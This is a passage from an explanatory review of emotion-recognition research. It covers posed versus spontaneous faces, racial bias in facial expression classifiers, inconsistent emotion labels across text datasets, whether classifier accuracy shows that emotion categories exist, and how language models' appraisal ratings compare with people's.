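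FACET identified the emotion correctly in 70% of the posed videos and 45% of the spontaneous ones. Its accuracy on individual databases ranged from 26% to 97%, and the posed Cohn-Kanade videos were among the easiest. The psychologists also scored how closely each face matched the movements that the FACS manual associates with the emotion in question. Posed faces averaged 50.8 and spontaneous faces 34.3, and this score accounted for about 26% of the variation in whether FACET was right.

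The videos that were easy or hard for FACET were also easy or hard for people. In a smaller test with 162 of the videos, 124 people and FACET were both right about 65% of the time, and they tended to make the same errors, such as mistaking fear for surprise. People were also more accurate when an expression looked intense and less accurate when it looked natural. One would expect this similarity from a program that imitates human judgement.

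The results have other possible explanations. FACET measured both the facial movements and the emotions, so a single error could affect both scores. The spontaneous videos also tended to show smaller faces and more head movement, which makes them harder for any program to classify. Their labels are also less certain, because they record the emotion that a film or task was meant to produce. In three of the spontaneous databases, FACET classified at least half of the surprise and fear videos as happiness. Some of the people in these videos may have been smiling, and some may have been amused.

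Basic-emotion researchers can also explain the drop in performance on spontaneous faces and still hold that there is a core signal, because spontaneous expressions are often weaker and people may be controlling them. The comparison shows that success with posed faces does not carry over to spontaneous ones, but it does not show whether spontaneous faces lack the signal or have a faint one.

Pictures collected from the web can also be posed. Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, examined 381 pictures from AffectNet and 380 from RAF-DB, both large web collections. They judged 46.5% of the AffectNet pictures and 35.3% of the RAF-DB pictures to be posed. These figures are rough. The researchers counted smiles without raised cheeks as posed, which is a disputed test, and judged other expressions by clues such as a plain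 background or a recognisable actor. They also sampled each emotion equally, although happy faces are much more common in both datasets. Even so, many "natural" training pictures probably show people performing for a camera.

### The effect of unrepresentative data

A model can also fail on a face because its training data contained too few similar faces. This problem is separate from the choice of theory and can occur with labels that nobody disputes.

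*The cross-race effect in automatic facial expression recognition violates measurement invariance* (Li, Yeh and Huang, 2023) compared two popular programs, the commercial FaceReader and the free DeepFace, on posed faces from two Western and two Taiwanese databases. DeepFace's emotion classifier was trained on FER2013. The study used only pictures on which at least 90% of human raters agreed. The table gives the programs' accuracy.

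| Expression | FaceReader, Western | FaceReader, Taiwanese | DeepFace, Western | DeepFace, Taiwanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 100% | 95.5% | 100% | 88.5% |
| Surprised | 100% | 93.2% | 68.2% | 65.2% |
| Angry | 98.2% | 64.7% | 85.7% | 61.8% |
| Sad | 100% | 58.7% | 79.1% | 47.8% |
| All four | 99.6% | 89.0% | 87.1% | 76.5% |

FaceReader did worse on the Taiwanese faces even when the researchers used its version for East Asian people. Part of the gap is due to age, because only the Taiwanese databases included older adults. On the younger Taiwanese faces, FaceReader scored 91.8%, still well below its result for Western faces. The human agreement figures may not be equally strict, because for one Taiwanese database the researchers had only four average ratings per picture, one for each combination of sex and age group.

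All four databases used posed basic emotions, so the category list alone cannot explain why the programs did worse on two of them. The most obvious explanation is that the programs learned mainly from Western faces, but people in the two places may also pose some emotions differently.

Inagaki and colleagues' networks give some evidence of such differences. When the researchers tested the Swedish-trained networks on Japanese faces, accuracy fell from 76% to 41%. For the Japanese-trained networks, it fell from 75% to 50% on Swedish faces. Chance was 14%, so some of what the networks had learned applied to both databases, but much of it did not.

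To find out which movements affected the networks' outputs, the researchers used software to add one action unit at a time to a neutral face, at increasing strengths, and recorded how each output changed. The responses of the two sets of networks had a correlation of 0.71 for "happy" and 0.69 for "surprised", but only 0.18 for "sad" and 0.12 for "angry". Lowering the brows increased the "angry" output in both sets. Pushing the lips forward into a funnel increased it in the Swedish-trained networks but decreased it in the Japanese-trained ones.

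Inagaki and colleagues interpret these differences as cultural, which is plausible. But they had only one database from each country, so differences in the instructions, the photography or the choice of people could have had the same effect. Basic-emotion theorists can find support in the shared movements for happiness and surprise, and their critics can find it in the networks' different use of the mouth in anger. The people in both databases were posing, so neither finding is about felt emotion.

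Khan and Stinson looked for racial differences in two models, one trained on AffectNet and the other on RAF-DB. They ran the models on FairFace, a collection of faces with roughly balanced race labels, and examined the people the models had assigned a negative emotion. Of these, 23.4% of those whom annotators had labeled white were smiling, compared with 33% of those labeled Black, 35.6% of those labeled East Asian and 37.7% of those labeled Southeast Asian.

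These percentages suggest that the models misread smiles more often in some groups than in others, but they do not measure that directly. Each percentage is the share of people with negative predictions who were smiling. Measuring how often the models misread smiles would require the share of smiling people who received negative predictions. A group that smiled more in the photographs could have a higher percentage even if the models treated smiles the same way in every group.

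Khan and Stinson also found that only 4% of their sample from the two training datasets had the darkest skin tones. If a shortage of data is the only cause of the models' errors, more photographs should help. But annotators may also read the same expression more negatively on some people's faces, and a model trained on more photographs labeled by the same annotators would learn that bias more accurately. Khan and Stinson wanted to check the labels for this bias, but had too few pictures of people with dark skin.

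A more balanced dataset would not solve the problem in the scowl example either. Imagine a second group of 1,000 people, 300 of them angry. Only 60 of the angry people scowl, and so do 70 of the others. Annotators again label every scowl "anger". The perfect scowl detector scores 100% in both groups, so a fairness audit that used these labels would find no difference between them. But the detector's precision for felt anger is 60% in the first group and 46% in the second.

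### One label in three text datasets

Datasets can use the same emotion word but teach a model different things. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (Öhman and Koufakou, 2026) studied this with three collections of English text.

| Dataset | Texts | Source | Label scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions | 54,263 | Reddit comments | 27 emotions and neutral |
| XED | 27,202 | Film subtitles | The psychologist Robert Plutchik's eight basic emotions and neutral |
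| BRIGHTER | 5,643 | Social media | Several emotions allowed per text |

All three lists include anger, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. But what a label covers can depend on which other labels are available. An annotator using GoEmotions can label a worried comment "nervousness", while one using XED might have to choose "fear" or nothing.

Öhman and Koufakou trained one language model with three output heads, one per dataset. A head is the last part of a network, which turns the network's internal description of a text into probabilities. Each head learned from its own dataset's labels, but all three could then score the same texts from the same internal description.

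On 2,765 BRIGHTER texts, the BRIGHTER head classified 70.8% as fearful and the GoEmotions head 7.6%. A researcher tracking fear on social media could report that most posts were fearful or that few were, depending on the training data. Yet the two heads ranked the texts from least to most fearful in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.897, so their scores differed mainly in how high they were.

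### Four levels of equivalence

Öhman and Koufakou describe four ways two models' scores for the same label can be related. They use log-odds, which are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a probability $p$.

| Level | How model B's scores relate to model A's | What would convert one to the other |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intercept equivalence | The log-odds differ by a constant | One number |
| 2. Positive affine equivalence | The log-odds also differ in spread | Two numbers |
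| 3. Nonlinear monotonic equivalence | The relation is a curve that never reverses the order | A whole curve |
| 4. Ordering divergence | The models rank the texts differently | No conversion that keeps the order |

At the first level, for example, model A might give a text a 10% chance of being fearful and model B 50%. The odds are 1 to 9 for A and 1 to 1 for B, so B's odds are nine times as high. With the same ratio, B would give 90% to a text that A gives 50%.

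A difference of this kind can arise because a label is more common in one training set than in another. Engineers can estimate the correction from the two frequencies without collecting new labels. Across 30 comparisons (five emotions and six ordered pairs of datasets), the average gap between two heads' probabilities was 0.193. Correcting for label frequency halved the gap to 0.096, and choosing the best constant reduced it to 0.076. Allowing a change of spread or a curve reduced it only slightly further, to 0.072 and 0.069 respectively.

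Label frequency therefore explains much of the disagreement about scale, and a researcher should check it before concluding that "fear" means different things in two datasets. Öhman and Koufakou also tested whether GoEmotions' finer categories caused the gap in fear scores. They combined its "nervousness" and "fear" scores, but the gap with BRIGHTER stayed above 0.5.

For surprise, however, the rank correlation between the XED and BRIGHTER heads on the BRIGHTER texts was only 0.329. The XED head ranked "My eye is black, my head hurts, but I'm happy, I won" higher for surprise than about 77% of the texts, but the BRIGHTER head ranked it higher than only 5%. Random variation in training is unlikely to explain this, because the XED head produced similar rankings each time the researchers retrained the model. Changing the cut-off or scale cannot remove this disagreement in ranking.

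### Using a model on another dataset

In a second experiment, Öhman and Koufakou trained a separate model on each dataset and tested it on the other two. They compared each transferred model with the "native" model, which was trained on the same dataset used for the test. Changing the cut-offs largely fixed some failures. The XED model's average F1 on BRIGHTER rose from 0.023 with its original cut-offs to 0.562 with cut-offs chosen for BRIGHTER, compared with 0.702 for the native model.

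The transferred models lost 55.3% of the native models' discrimination overall, and 81.7% for surprise. Discrimination is a model's ability to give higher scores to texts that carry a label than to texts that do not. Changing the cut-offs does not restore it.

Two models can rank texts similarly and still differ in this way. In 23 of the 30 comparisons, the heads' rank correlation was at least 0.70, but in 15 of these the transferred model lost at least half of the native model's discrimination, possibly because the models agree about the many texts that clearly do not express an emotion and disagree about the few that might. Agreement between models therefore does not show that either predicts a given set of annotators' labels well, let alone that it identifies what the writers felt.

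A single model trained on all three datasets with one shared set of labels had a lower F1 than separate models on BRIGHTER (0.672 instead of 0.713) and GoEmotions (0.418 instead of 0.468), and about the same F1 on XED. Giving each dataset its own output head eliminated the drop on BRIGHTER and reduced it on GoEmotions.

The choice of training data can also change a study's conclusion. Öhman and Koufakou compared two collections of tweets, from 2016 and 2017, that none of the heads had been trained on. All three heads gave the 2016 tweets slightly higher raw surprise scores on average. When the researchers converted the scores to ranks to remove differences of scale, the BRIGHTER head still ranked the 2016 tweets higher on average, but the XED head ranked the 2017 tweets higher. The differences in rank were small, at about 2.4 and 1.5 percentile points, and the researchers did not correct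 for multiple comparisons. The tweets' own labels showed almost no difference between the years, so they cannot be used to determine which head was closer to the truth.

### Subject matter or label scheme?

The experiment cannot show that the label schemes caused these differences, because the datasets also contain different kinds of writing by different people. For instance, film characters may express surprise in short exclamations, while social media users may describe a surprising event. A head trained on subtitles could then give low scores to posts about surprising events even if both sets of annotators followed the same rules.

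Having the heads score the same texts does not remove this difficulty, because they learned from different texts. Öhman and Koufakou say their comparison shows that the heads differ, but not whether the cause is the guidelines, the meaning of the labels or the type of text.

The released BRIGHTER labels hide some disagreements between annotators, such as when one saw a positive emotion and another a negative one. Transferred models at first seemed to make more errors on these texts, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared texts with the same released labels. The researchers also had a language model look for mistakes in the training labels. Correcting these brought no consistent improvement, but it changed only 62 texts across the three datasets, too few to rule out a larger effect of labelling errors.

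A clearer test would have the same annotators label the same texts under two schemes, so that only the scheme changed. Researchers could also apply one scheme to several kinds of writing. BRIGHTER already covers 28 languages under a single scheme, and Öhman and Koufakou suggest using it to test whether "fear" behaves consistently when the label list and guidelines stay the same.

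## Does a classifier's success show that its categories exist?

A classifier's success doesn't establish that its categories exist, because it can succeed for other reasons. When a program can distinguish fear from sadness in brain scans it wasn't trained on, some researchers conclude that each emotion has its own biological signature. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* (Azari, Westlin and colleagues, 2020) lists several studies that claim to have found such signatures. A reliable signature would suggest that fear is a natural kind, a category that exists whether or not anyone has a word for it, as gold does.

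### What a classifier needs

Suppose somebody divides adults into "tall" and "short" at the median height and trains a program to predict the label from shoe size. Height varies continuously, so the line does not separate two kinds of people. The program will still do well. If height and shoe size follow bell curves and have a correlation of $\rho$, a program that splits shoe sizes at their median will be right this often:

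$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

With a correlation of 0.7, a classifier is right about 75% of the time. Even a correlation of 0.2 gives 56%, which a researcher with several hundred participants could distinguish from guessing. A classifier can learn almost any division of structured data this way, if the division has some relation to the measurements.

The program may also detect something that merely accompanies the label. If an experimenter's frightening stories involve more running than the sad ones, a program could separate them by brain activity related to movement. Azari and colleagues point to an analysis that pooled many brain-imaging studies, in which experimenters had tended to induce different emotions in different ways. A classifier could identify the method as well as the emotion.

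Success is therefore weak evidence, because both sides of the dispute expect it. As an invented example, suppose a classifier would beat chance 95% of the time if emotions were natural kinds and 85% of the time if they were not. Someone who considered the two possibilities equally likely should raise their confidence in natural kinds from 50% to only 53% after a success, but lower it to 25% after a failure.

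A signature that stayed the same from study to study would be better evidence. So far, the patterns that researchers report for a given emotion have varied. According to Azari and colleagues, patterns in bodily signals vary even when studies use the same methods and stimuli and draw participants from the same population. In brain imaging, small samples and differences in data processing could explain some of the variation.

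### The same data with and without labels

Azari and colleagues, including the constructionist Lisa Feldman Barrett, used three datasets to compare a classifier trained on the emotion labels with clustering, in which a program looks for groups of similar measurements. If emotion categories are the main structure in the data, the groups should match the labels.

| Data | Labels | Classifier's accuracy | Chance | Clusters |
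|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans of 16 people | Happiness, sadness, fear | 46.06% | 33.3% | One to three per person, with labels mixed |
| Heart and circulation of 46 people | Each person's three most common emotion words | 47.1% | Estimated by shuffling labels | Number varied by person, with labels mixed |
| Ratings of 908 film clips | Nine emotions | 47.04% | 11.11% | Three, with labels mixed |

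In the brain-scan study, participants imagined themselves in spoken scenarios meant to make them happy, sad or afraid. Some scenarios were deliberately atypical, such as those involving unpleasant kinds of happiness. Each person heard 30 scenarios per emotion, twice each, over six scanning runs. The classifier learned from five of a person's runs and predicted the labels in the sixth. If the two hearings of a scenario fell in different runs, the classifier could have gained some accuracy by recognising the scenario instead of the emotion.

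For the clustering, Azari and colleagues used a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the scans as points from one or more bell-shaped clouds. Adding clouds generally improves the fit, so they chose the number with the Bayesian information criterion:

$$\text{BIC} = k \ln n - 2 \ln L$$

Here $k$ is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, $n$ is the number of scans, and $L$ measures how well the model fits them. Lower values of the criterion are better, so an extra cluster has to improve the fit enough to justify its added complexity. Eight of the 16 people had only one cluster, six had two, and two had three. In people with more than one, the clusters mixed the three emotions and did not correspond to how pleasant or arousing the scenarios were. The model did use the emotion labels to let the proportions of the clusters differ between emotions, which should have made a match easier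 to find.

The bodily signals came from everyday life, and the labels were the participants' own words. Participants wore sensors for 14 days over three weeks, and a phone app asked what they were feeling whenever their heart rate changed markedly for more than eight seconds without movement. They used some words more often than others, so a third was not a fair estimate of chance accuracy. To get a better estimate, Azari and colleagues shuffled the training labels 1,000 times and retrained the classifier each time. The accuracy with the real labels was in the top 5% of the resulting averages.

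The three participants shown in detail had four, five and seven clusters. None of the clusters corresponded neatly to an emotion word, yet the classifier was right between 74% and 82% of the time for these participants. Some of that accuracy may come from one word being much more common than the others. Even so, the classifier could do well for somebody whose measurements did not fall into groups matching their words.

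The film-clip data came from an earlier study by Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner. Some participants said which of 34 emotions a clip made them feel, and others rated their reactions on 14 scales, such as pleasantness and safety. Azari and colleagues labelled each clip with the emotion participants reported most often and kept the nine emotions that occurred often enough. The classifier used the 14 ratings to predict these labels and did more than four times as well as chance.

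The clusters in these data do not necessarily count against the labels. One cluster contained clips labelled adoration, aesthetic appreciation, awe, nostalgia, romance and sexual desire, which are all usually pleasant. The three remaining labels, anxiety, disgust and fear, are usually unpleasant. The program may have found a coarser division that is compatible with the labels, just as sorting animals into birds and mammals is compatible with the existence of owls.

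Clustering methods also make assumptions and can give different results, so the output of one method can't be treated as the true list of emotions. When Azari and colleagues analysed the 34 emotion words themselves, one method showed no clear way to reduce them to a smaller set, while another suggested five underlying dimensions. Cowen and Keltner's original analysis had suggested at least 24.

Supporters of the semantic-space view would not expect separate clusters. *Clarifying the Conceptualization, Dimensionality, and Structure of Emotion* (Cowen and Keltner, 2018) reports gradients even between feelings such as fear and disgust. A lack of clusters is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that emotions have sharp boundaries than against the semantic-space view.

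### Could the clustering have missed real categories?

Azari and colleagues tested their clustering method on artificial brain scans that contained known emotion categories. Each emotion activated its own randomly chosen regions, by amounts that varied from scan to scan, and the researchers then added random noise. After clustering the scans, they named each cluster after its most common emotion and counted how many scans matched the name of their cluster. The method recovered the known categories. Even at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.01, 40% of the scans matched, compared with what the researchers took to be a chance level of 33.3%. The ratios they cite from published research range from 0.35 to 203.6.

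The 40% figure is weak support, because naming a cluster after its most common emotion raises the score even when the clusters are random. Dividing 180 scans, 60 per emotion, into three random groups of 60 would give an average match of between 38% and 39%. The control is more useful at realistic noise levels, but its artificial noise was random and so lacked the patterns unrelated to emotion that real scans contain, some of which may be much stronger than any trace of emotion. The researchers also compressed each scan before clustering, keeping the patterns along which the scans varied most, and this could remove a faint emotional signal.

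Azari and colleagues concede much of this. They say the emotion categories could be real but the measurements might be too noisy, sparse or heavily compressed for clustering to find them. The clusters might then reflect the time of day or what someone had for breakfast. A supervised classifier could still detect the emotion, because it uses the labels to find the relevant differences in the measurements.

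Their other explanation is that a word like "fear" covers a varied population of episodes with no shared signature, which fits the variety Le Mau and colleagues found in actors' faces. Experimenters usually choose stereotypical examples, so a classifier may learn what those examples have in common. Azari and colleagues say they cannot tell from their results which explanation is right. The results do show that a classifier can beat chance on data in which a reasonable search finds no groups matching the labels.

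### Sixteen expressions in six million videos

Researchers have also used classifiers as measuring instruments to test whether people around the world make similar faces in similar situations. The best-known example is *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, a 2021 study by Cowen, Keltner and four researchers at Google.

*Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (Cowen and Prasad, 2021) describes how the team trained the classifier. Raters first searched public videos for clips likely to show expressions from categories the researchers had chosen in advance. Annotators then marked which of 28 categories they saw in each clip. The team gave them no training, definitions or examples because it wanted to know how an average person would perceive the expression. According to Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*,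 English speakers in India gave 273,599 ratings of 186,744 clips, each one to three seconds long. The researchers based their analysis on 16 of the categories.

A second network identified the situation in three million videos, choosing among 653 contexts such as weddings and weight lifting. For each of 12 world regions, the researchers calculated how strongly each expression was associated with each context. If $C^A_{ij}$ is the correlation between expression $i$ and context $j$ in region $A$, they could compare two regions by correlating their whole tables:

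$$S_{AB} = \operatorname{corr}\left(C^A_{ij},\, C^B_{ij}\right) \quad \text{over all } i \text{ and } j$$

The similarity between two regions is high when, for example, "awe" is associated with fireworks and "triumph" with sport in both. Cowen and Prasad report that 70% of the associations in each region were shared around the world. Neighbouring regions were generally more alike than distant ones, which suggests that culture also influences the associations.

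The second network's input included people's faces, so its context labels might have depended on their expressions. To rule this out, the researchers analysed another three million videos with a program that identified the context from titles and descriptions alone. The associations were slightly weaker but similar. All 16 expressions also had distinct associations with contexts, which would be surprising if faces conveyed only pleasantness and arousal.

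In a University of California, Berkeley, news release by Yasmin Anwar, Keltner said the findings support Darwin's theory that emotional expression is universal among humans. Cowen was more cautious, telling Scientific American that the team did not claim to know what people were feeling. Jeffrey Cohn, a co-creator of the Cohn-Kanade dataset who reviewed the study before publication, also warned that no expression corresponds to exactly one emotion.

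### Were the categories built into the result?

In a commentary on the study, Barrett objects that the classifier had learned the annotators' beliefs. The annotators came from one country and had to describe faces with emotion words such as "anger" instead of physical descriptions such as "scowl". Barrett argues that no later analysis, however sophisticated, could remove the human inference from the labels.

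The list of words could have steered people's answers, as in forced-choice experiments. What surrounds a face can also steer them. *Context Reconsidered* (Barrett, 2022) gives the example of a close-up photograph in which the tennis player Serena Williams seems to be screaming in terror. The full picture shows her celebrating a victory over her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open.

This example shows one way expectations could have entered the study. The annotators watched a clip with one face highlighted, so they could have used the surroundings to choose a label. The classifier received only the face, but a face can contain clues to its surroundings. Cowen recalls in *Semantic Spaces, Big Data, and AI in Emotion Science* that the network labelled anyone wearing sunglasses as expressing pride, and that the team discarded many of its outputs because of such biases. If some subtler clue remained,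 such as the light of fireworks on a face at night, it could have created an association between "awe" and fireworks in every region.

Cowen and Prasad report that the classifier performed consistently across demographic groups on a separate set of faces. This is somewhat reassuring, but those faces had similar expression labels, so the check could not detect a mistaken belief that both groups of annotators shared. The analysis of titles and descriptions guards against this better because it makes the context labels independent of the face, although it does not remove clues such as lighting from the expression labels.

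If the researchers had called the 16 outputs "pattern 1" to "pattern 16", every correlation would be the same. The annotators' beliefs determined which faces the classifier grouped together, but those beliefs alone could not make people's faces at firework displays similar in different parts of the world. Unless clues like lighting explain the correlations, the study is therefore evidence that some facial behaviour varies with the situation in similar ways across regions.

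Renaming the outputs removes the evidence that pattern 7, for example, expresses awe. It also makes the number 16 seem less significant, because the researchers kept only part of an initial list of 28. A different list might have produced another set of consistent associations, just as researchers could divide people by height at many different points and still predict the groups from shoe size.

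Consistency across regions also doesn't show that people inherit the expressions. People in different regions watch some of the same films and sports, and may have learned similar ways of behaving in front of a camera. They also choose which videos to publish, and may prefer those in which everyone's reaction looks right for the occasion.

### Mimicry in six countries

*Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (Brooks, Kim and colleagues, 2024) later addressed several of these problems. It criticises earlier classifiers, including the one behind the 16 expressions, for learning from a single culture's ratings. Cowen and Keltner were among the researchers. Brooks works at Hume AI, a company Cowen founded to develop software that interprets faces and voices. The company therefore has a commercial interest in showing that expressions carry many distinct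 meanings. That interest makes independent replication more valuable, though it does not show that the results are wrong. The team has published its code and summary data, and offers the images on request for non-commercial research.

The researchers asked 5,833 people in China, Ethiopia, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela to imitate the faces in 4,659 photographs. Participants photographed themselves with a webcam and used a list of 48 emotions and mental states to rate what the person in the original picture seemed to be feeling. Another 7,957 people rated imitations made in their own country.

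The researchers then trained a network to use an imitation to predict the original expression's average ratings in every country. They had assigned the photographs at random, so someone wearing sunglasses was no more likely to be imitating pride than fear. Learning about sunglasses, age or lighting would therefore have done little to improve the network's predictions.

The model had a separate output for each of the 48 terms in each country, 288 in all. It was not given the information that the Spanish "enojo" means anger, or even that "joy" means the same thing in India and the United States. If the outputs for "anger" and "enojo" rose and fell together, that reflected how people used the words for faces.

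The team next ran the network on the original photographs and looked for patterns that appeared in both its predictions and people's ratings. If $X$ contains the predictions and $Y$ the ratings, the method finds a set of weights $\alpha$ that makes the following as large as possible:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X\alpha,\, Y\alpha), \qquad \text{with } \lVert\alpha\rVert = 1$$

The condition on the right stops the method from increasing the result just by using bigger weights. Each further set of weights has to be at right angles to the earlier ones, so that it captures something new. The researchers found 28 such dimensions that held up on photographs left out of the calculation.

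They judged 21 of these to have very similar meanings in all six countries. For 12, including anger, boredom and concentration, people used the most direct translations of the same term. Another four were close matches, such as "contemplation" in some countries and "doubt" in others. The remaining five, including calmness and confusion, had consistent meanings everywhere, but the results were not statistically significant in Ethiopia, which had the fewest participants. Other expressions varied more. People in three countries associated one expression with awkwardness, while people in Ethiopia associated it with determination and people in Venezuela with craving.

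This design removes the objection that one culture's annotators supplied all the labels, and greatly weakens the objection about appearance. However, participants in India and South Africa used English, so the study covered six countries but only four languages. More than a third of the original photographs came from searches for emotional words and situations, which may favour recognisable expressions.

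The objection about emotion words also remains, because participants had to choose at least one term from the researchers' list and could not reject it altogether or describe the face as simply "scowling". The list was much broader than Ekman's six emotions and included "concentration", which suits a woman scowling at a crossword. But the results could not have included any dimension of meaning that the 48 terms did not capture.

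Brooks and colleagues call the imitators' ratings "self-reports", but the ratings are perceived-emotion labels, because the imitators were describing the expression and not their own feelings. The researchers state that they studied what faces convey to other people. On that question, their evidence for shared meanings is stronger than the 2021 study's.

Their results do not support sharply separated categories. If a face halfway along the "fear" dimension were simply ambiguous, some people should see strong fear and others none, so ratings should be especially spread out there. They were no more spread out than at a quarter or three-quarters of the way along. People seem to have agreed that the halfway faces showed a moderate amount of the emotion, or a blend.

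### Faces and reported feelings

In another 2024 study, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues did ask people about their own feelings. They collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching 2,185 short videos, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan. The viewers reported what they felt using 34 emotion terms, and the analysis found 21 dimensions of feeling common to the English and Japanese reports. Several of these researchers were also at Hume AI.

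The researchers then tried to predict the feelings from the faces. They described each recording with 102 scores, some from human annotators and the rest from a network trained on the judgements of English speakers in India. The scores predicted at least 12 dimensions of reported feeling. However, single recordings correlated only weakly with the average feelings that a video produced (0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan). When the researchers averaged across many people's faces, the correlations rose to 0.70 and 0.80, after an adjustment for the limited number of viewers.

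Averages do better because individual differences cancel out. If one recording captures a share $r_1^2$ of the relevant variation in the average expression, the average of $N$ recordings captures

$$r_N^2 = \left(1 + \frac{1 - r_1^2}{N r_1^2}\right)^{-1}$$

In the United States, one recording captured 14.5%. By this formula, the average of 15 would capture about 72%.

These results partly avoid the circularity, because different people labelled the faces and reported the feelings. If the annotators' categories were unrelated to anyone's experience, they should not have helped predict the reports for videos held out of training. Basic-emotion and semantic-space researchers can reasonably count this in their favour.

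But the main analyses compared each prediction with reports from other viewers, so they show what faces reveal about a video's usual effect. A funny video could make an audience smile and report amusement even if the people who smiled most were not the most amused. People in trial runs had also said they were suppressing their reactions, so the researchers told participants to use their faces expressively and let others understand their feelings. The recordings are therefore better evidence of how people communicate feelings than of what their faces do unprompted. The Japanese results came from only 61 people.

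### Evidence that would break the circle

A stronger test would begin without emotion words. Researchers could record people in everyday life, describe their faces only by movement, and let a program group the movements. Without changing the groups, they would then test whether these predicted the situations and privately reported feelings of a new set of people, including some in societies with little exposure to Western media. Basic-emotion theorists would expect one family of movements to recur whatever people were angry about, and constructionists would not.

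Reverse correlation removes the theory from a different step, the choice of faces. Experimenters show people randomly generated facial movements, rather than expressions chosen beforehand, and work out which movements lead them to choose a particular emotion. *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* describes how researchers used this method to model more than 60 emotions with Western European and East Asian participants. But participants still answer with emotion words, and the result shows what they expect anger, for example, to look like, which may differ from how angry people look.

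Researchers could also compare label schemes. They might label the same recordings with basic emotions, with appraisals such as "something is blocking my goal", and with arbitrary groupings matched in number and size. Classifiers might beat chance on all three. If the basic emotion labels predicted people's later behaviour better than the other two did, that would be much better evidence for basic emotions than a classifier's accuracy on those labels.

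Such tests need more varied material than most studies have used. Azari and colleagues recommend recording people's bodily signals, goals, appraisals and surroundings, and using an objective trigger to choose which moments to record, as the heart-rate study did. They also note that most studies test whether a classifier works on new people or on new kinds of stimulus, but not both. A much harder test for a fear classifier trained on film viewers would be to recognise fear in new people in daily life, whether they ran away, froze or fought back.

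## Do language and vision-language models carry the disputed categories?

A classifier trained on FER2013 or CASME II learned its emotion categories from labels anyone can look up. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from large amounts of ordinary text. Vision-language models, which can also process pictures or video, learn from captioned images as well. If one of these models describes the scowling woman as angry, the source of the category is harder to trace.

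### Three routes

A model can pick up emotion categories from everyday language during pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. To predict well, it has to learn what events and behaviour people describe with words such as "anger" and "guilt". These categories come from general English usage rather than from one theory, although the text also includes writing about psychology and may include public emotion datasets.

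Labelled data is another possible source. After pretraining, developers train the model further on smaller datasets they have chosen. If these include faces or texts labelled with basic emotions, the model will learn to predict the labels, as an ordinary classifier does. Developers of commercial models seldom publish which datasets they used.

The categories may also come from the researcher, who has to choose the emotion words used to test a model. An experiment with fifteen words will produce results about fifteen emotions, whether or not the model would otherwise sort emotions into those categories.

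Categories learned from language should be present after pretraining and should reflect how people use the words. Categories learned from labelled data should appear or sharpen when the model trains on that data. Results that depend on the researcher's word list should change when the list changes.

### Sharper categories than people's

*Too Categorical to be Human* (2026), by researchers at Pennsylvania State University, compares how people and language models evaluate emotional situations. It uses 15 emotions and 17 appraisal questions from a 1985 study by the psychologists Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth. The emotions are Ekman's six plus nine others, including guilt, boredom and hope. The questions cover, for example, how pleasant a situation is, how much effort it requires and who is responsible for it.

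The researchers prepared 270 everyday scenarios, 14 to 25 for each emotion. The language model GPT-4o wrote many of them, eight annotators checked them, and the researchers edited them until each clearly evoked its intended emotion. People and models then received the same kind of prompt, which asked them to imagine being in the scenario and specified the emotion they were to feel.

The team had 72 Americans rate 30 scenarios each and kept the data from 41 of them after quality checks. That left an average of 3.7 ratings per question for each scenario. Eight models rated all the scenarios.

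Each scenario becomes a point with 17 coordinates, and each emotion becomes a cloud of points. To measure how far apart two clouds are, the researchers used the Wasserstein-2 distance. For clouds $X$ and $Y$ with $n$ points each, it is

$$W_2(X,Y) = \sqrt{\min_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i - y_{\pi(i)}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\pi$ pairs the points of one cloud with those of the other, and the formula uses the pairing with the smallest total squared distance. The researchers averaged this distance over all 105 pairs of emotions. To measure variety within an emotion, they repeatedly split its scenarios into random halves and averaged the distance between the halves. Dividing the first average by the second gives a separation ratio, which is high when emotions are far apart and the scenarios within each emotion are similar.

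The table shows the results for people, for the models with the lowest and highest ratios, and for GPT-5.6 Luna.

| | Between emotions | Within an emotion | Ratio | Ratio with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.65 | 3.60 | 1.29 | – |
| QwQ 32B | 5.31 | 2.80 | 1.90 | 1.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.38 | 2.22 | 2.43 | 1.66 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 5.44 | 2.15 | 2.53 | 1.80 |

In the eight models' ratings, emotions were 14% to 17% further apart than in people's ratings, and each emotion varied 22% to 40% less. All 15 emotions varied less in every model than in people. The greater separation and the lower variation are linked because the researchers standardised the ratings, which fixed the total spread on each question. Ratings that vary less within emotions will therefore tend to differ more between them.

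The last column corrects for an unfair comparison. The average of three or four people's ratings contains random error, which makes the human clouds look more spread out, while each model's single answer counted as exact. When the researchers added similar error to the models' ratings, more than half of the gap in the ratio disappeared for every model. The remaining difference between emotions was statistically significant for all eight models, and the difference within emotions was consistently significant for all but QwQ. The models' categories do seem sharper than people's, but the uncorrected ratios exaggerate the difference.

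A classifier that predicted the emotion from the 17 ratings alone gave a similar result. Its macro-F1 was 0.26 with people's ratings and 0.63 to 0.80 with the models' ratings, or 0.52 to 0.69 with added noise. Chance was 0.07. With people's ratings, it labeled half of the disgust scenarios as contempt and 47% of the shame scenarios as guilt. With the models' ratings, the rates were 17% and 23%.

The researchers also asked people and models which appraisals distinguish one emotion from another. The models' answers partly matched the differences in their own ratings, with average rank correlations between 0.24 and 0.55. For people, the correlation was 0.06. A model that rates situations partly from a verbal description of the emotion would produce this pattern, which fits the idea that the categories come from language.

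### What the prompt and the questions decided

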